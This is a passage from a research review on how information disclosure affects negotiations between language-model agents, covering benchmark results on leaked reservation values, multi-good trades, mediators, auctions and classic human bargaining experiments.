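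The supplier's share of the surplus was highest in this last group, at 56 percent in one setting and 68 percent in the other. These shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124. They exclude any deal made at the purchaser's limit, where the supplier would have taken the whole surplus. Huang and colleagues also report that agreement almost disappeared in one setting when the supplier knew of the purchaser's weak position but not its limit. But each condition had only three runs, and according to a figure caption, the data do not establish which agreement results belong to which condition. The study is therefore weak evidence about efficiency and only suggestive about how the surplus is divided.

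Together, the three studies suggest that knowing the other side's reservation value helps an agent most when it also controls the offers. *Who Should Know What?* provides the strongest evidence, because it varied which agent started and found this pattern in nine of the ten models.

### The cost of revealing a limit

An agent can also reveal its reservation value by accident. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how often this happens and what it might cost. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a language model negotiates for a simulated person over refunds, medical bills, deposits and similar matters. The model is given the worst terms the person would accept. Its counterpart is a scripted program that concedes gradually unless the model reveals this limit. If it does, the program offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions.

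Liu ran 17 openly available models through 1,435 scenarios each. Their agreement rates ranged from 29 to 82 percent. Depending on the model, they revealed their client's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations and agreed to terms worse than the limit in 1 to 26 percent. All but one were better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret. In one case, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145. The company paid $145.

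To measure how much disclosing the limit worsened a model's deals, Liu added a sentence stating the limit to the model's first message and compared the results with ordinary runs of the same scenarios, using two small models. On Liu's scale, 0 means a deal exactly at the limit and 1 means the best terms a faithful agent could have obtained.

| | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement rate, all matched scenarios | −18 points | −11 points |
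| Change in surplus, where both runs reached a deal and the ordinary run had not revealed the limit | −0.30 | −0.32 |
| Number of pairs behind the change in surplus | 609 | 344 |

Disclosure thus made deals less likely and reduced the discloser's gain from those that were reached. Deals could fail even though the program always offered enough to satisfy the person, because an offer exactly at the person's limit gives them no gain from accepting. A model that kept asking for more could run out of turns or cause the program to end the negotiation.

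The loss of about 0.3 partly reflects the test's design, because Liu wrote the program to exploit any disclosed limit. Liu acknowledges that current language models often bargain less ruthlessly, citing *Used Car Salesbots?* as evidence. The figure therefore better indicates what a skilled opponent could take than what a typical one takes now.

Frequent disclosure is more worrying for proposals that depend on secrecy, because an agent cannot reveal its type only to a committed counterpart if it has already mentioned its limit in conversation. Better instructions may not be enough to prevent this. Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of its duties, which did not significantly improve its overall success. Another set of instructions reduced breaches of duty but also cut the agreement rate from 59 to 26 percent. A separate program that screens outgoing messages might work better.

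### When more information reduces the total gain

When agents negotiate only a price, every completed deal in a given case creates the same surplus. Deals over several goods can create different amounts, so agents may reach an agreement and still miss part of the possible surplus. *Who Should Know What?* tested this with trades in two goods, X and Y. Both agents knew who owned what. They also saw either how the other agent ranked the goods or exactly how much it valued each.

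In one test market, A owns two units of X and one of Y, and values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55. B owns one unit of X and two of Y, and values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| A gives one X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |
| A gives one X for one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, an equal exchange of two units for two is an obvious proposal. If A sees the exact values, it can tell that B would still gain from giving two units of Y for one unit of X. A gets 45 more from this trade than from the equal exchange, but the total falls by a quarter.

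Across 90 markets, GPT-6 Sol obtained 97.7 percent of the maximum total gain when agents saw rankings and 90.8 percent when they saw exact values. Exact values also lowered GPT-5.1's result, from 97.2 to 88.4 percent, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 percent, because it found better trades with more information. With ten goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models.

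Disclosing exact values also changed how the gains were divided. In markets where B had more room to exploit A, disclosure raised B's gain under GPT-6 Sol by 11.1 percent of the maximum total and reduced A's by 22.5 percent. Under Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, both sides benefited on average in every group of markets. The same disclosure can therefore help both sides, or help one side less than it hurts the other, depending on how the agents use it.

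A mediator avoided some of this waste. In another test with four models, a third copy of the model proposed a trade that would maximise the total gain, and each side privately accepted or rejected it. Results were best, and close to the maximum, when the mediator saw exact values. In direct negotiation on the same markets, all four models created more value when they saw only rankings. These results support giving full information to a sealed process that releases only a proposed deal. With less information, however, the mediator did worse than direct negotiation because it could not ask the agents questions.

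The largest losses occurred in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stopped when a bid was below the asking price. When agents saw everyone's exact values instead of rankings, total gains fell for nine of the ten models. They fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4 to 62.1 percent with Grok 4.7. Sellers set prices further above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with all but one. The two sides then missed trades that would have benefited both.

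This resembles the earlier case of two firm programs that each demand 60. The agents knew how much there was to gain, but not what share the others would demand, and they could not revise their prices. In a smaller test with four models, the sellers' share of the realised gains fell when only the buyers were given exact values and rose when only the sellers were. The informed side benefited, unlike in *Used Car Salesbots?*.

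Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) also found in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* that shared information solved only part of the problem. In their experiment, two agents order materials from a common supply for private projects. Each can send up to five non-binding messages before ordering. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing. Each game has four rounds.

Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini played 120 games in which each agent saw the other's complete project specifications from the start.

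| | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with excess orders | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Average share of the best possible joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that reached the best joint reward | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor plans that the agents repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |

These figures measure only efficiency. Visible projects prevented some failures but did not help the agents find the best plan more often. The agents also became more likely to keep an inferior plan after it had worked once.

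Agents abandoned an agreed plan in 14.8 percent of rounds when projects were private and 13.8 percent when they were visible, based on transcripts labelled by a language model. Yao and colleagues think that agents often failed to keep their earlier promises when placing the final order. Knowing the other agent's projects did little to solve this. A binding program might, because it would place the agreed order.

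### People who know each other's prizes

Economists had shown decades earlier that information affects how people bargain. In *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (1979), Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf asked pairs of players to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize, and the two players' prizes could differ in value. If they failed to agree, neither won anything.

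Players who knew only their own prize tended to share the tickets equally. When both players knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, agreements moved towards giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Standard bargaining theory predicted that knowing the other player's prize would make no difference, because each player's reservation value was zero tickets either way and more tickets were always better.

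Roth and Keith Murnighan followed this with *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), in which one player could win $20 and the other $5. They varied which players knew both prizes and whether the players knew what each other had been told. Dividing the tickets equally gives each player 50, while equalising expected winnings gives 80 to the player with the $5 prize and 20 to the other, so each expects $4.

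Agreements near the 80–20 division appeared mainly when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes and could therefore point to the difference and ask for compensation. The risk of disagreement depended more on whether each player knew what information the other had, and disagreements were more common when the players did not know this.

These results suggest that secret or one-sided inspection can hinder agreement. A player that has seen both prizes may make a demand that it considers fair but that seems unreasonable to a counterpart who doesn't know what the player has seen. Even open disclosure can add a second standard of fairness to a negotiation that previously had only one obvious solution.

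Knowing both prizes moved people towards equal expected winnings, whereas exact values led GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 to make less equal deals. The tasks were too different to attribute this difference to the negotiators alone. For example, Roth's subjects could make many offers, and the models' divisions became more equal when they were allowed more messages.

### Trained habits and trusted prompts

Current language models may reach agreements for reasons that would not apply to more determined negotiators. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied nine models bargaining over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for its product would be high or low, but the researchers never told the seller. The study therefore cannot measure the effect of disclosure, but it shows how often private information prevented a deal.

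In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, the models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus, before subtracting any cost of delay. However, the weakest model from each provider accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations on average, while the strongest models never did.

Buyers and sellers divided the surplus more equally than theory predicts. In the researchers' benchmark, the more patient side takes most of the surplus because it loses less by waiting. When the prompts made the seller much more patient, buyers got 40.2 percent, compared with about 13 percent in the benchmark. When the prompts made the buyer much more patient, buyers got 70.9 percent, compared with about 91 percent in the benchmark.

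A trained preference for fairness could explain this pull towards the middle, but does not explain all the results. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu conclude that no single effect of training accounts for these differences. Yao and colleagues found that some equal splits came from a lack of information. Equal orders that led to a poor result fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent of rounds when the agents could see each other's projects.

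The stakes were also low. The models did not bear the losses themselves, and the goods in *Used Car Salesbots?* were worth only a few dollars. Developers may train agents much harder to win negotiations over mergers or military resources, and the reinforcement-learning results suggest that such training could change who benefits from information.

The private information in these studies was mainly valuations and costs. None of the experiments tested whether revealing a hidden strength, like B's in the 100-unit example, prevents conflict.

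The agents also did not have to verify what they learned. The prompt gave them a number, and they had no reason to suspect a forgery. In most cases they had no choice about whether to disclose their exact values, so the results provide little evidence about what an agent would infer from a refusal. Other experiments have had language models read each other's programs in games with known payoffs, or decide how much of an invention to reveal in a supposedly secure environment. But none of these studies let an agent check its counterpart's policy before deciding whether to reveal its reservation value.

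A more direct test would give each agent a strength hidden from its counterpart and let the agents fight, with fighting reducing their payoffs. Some pairs would bargain without inspection, some would bargain after the experiment automatically revealed their strengths, and some could submit programs that disclose their strength only to a counterpart with an acceptable policy. The researchers would need to report the payoffs of weak and strong agents separately.
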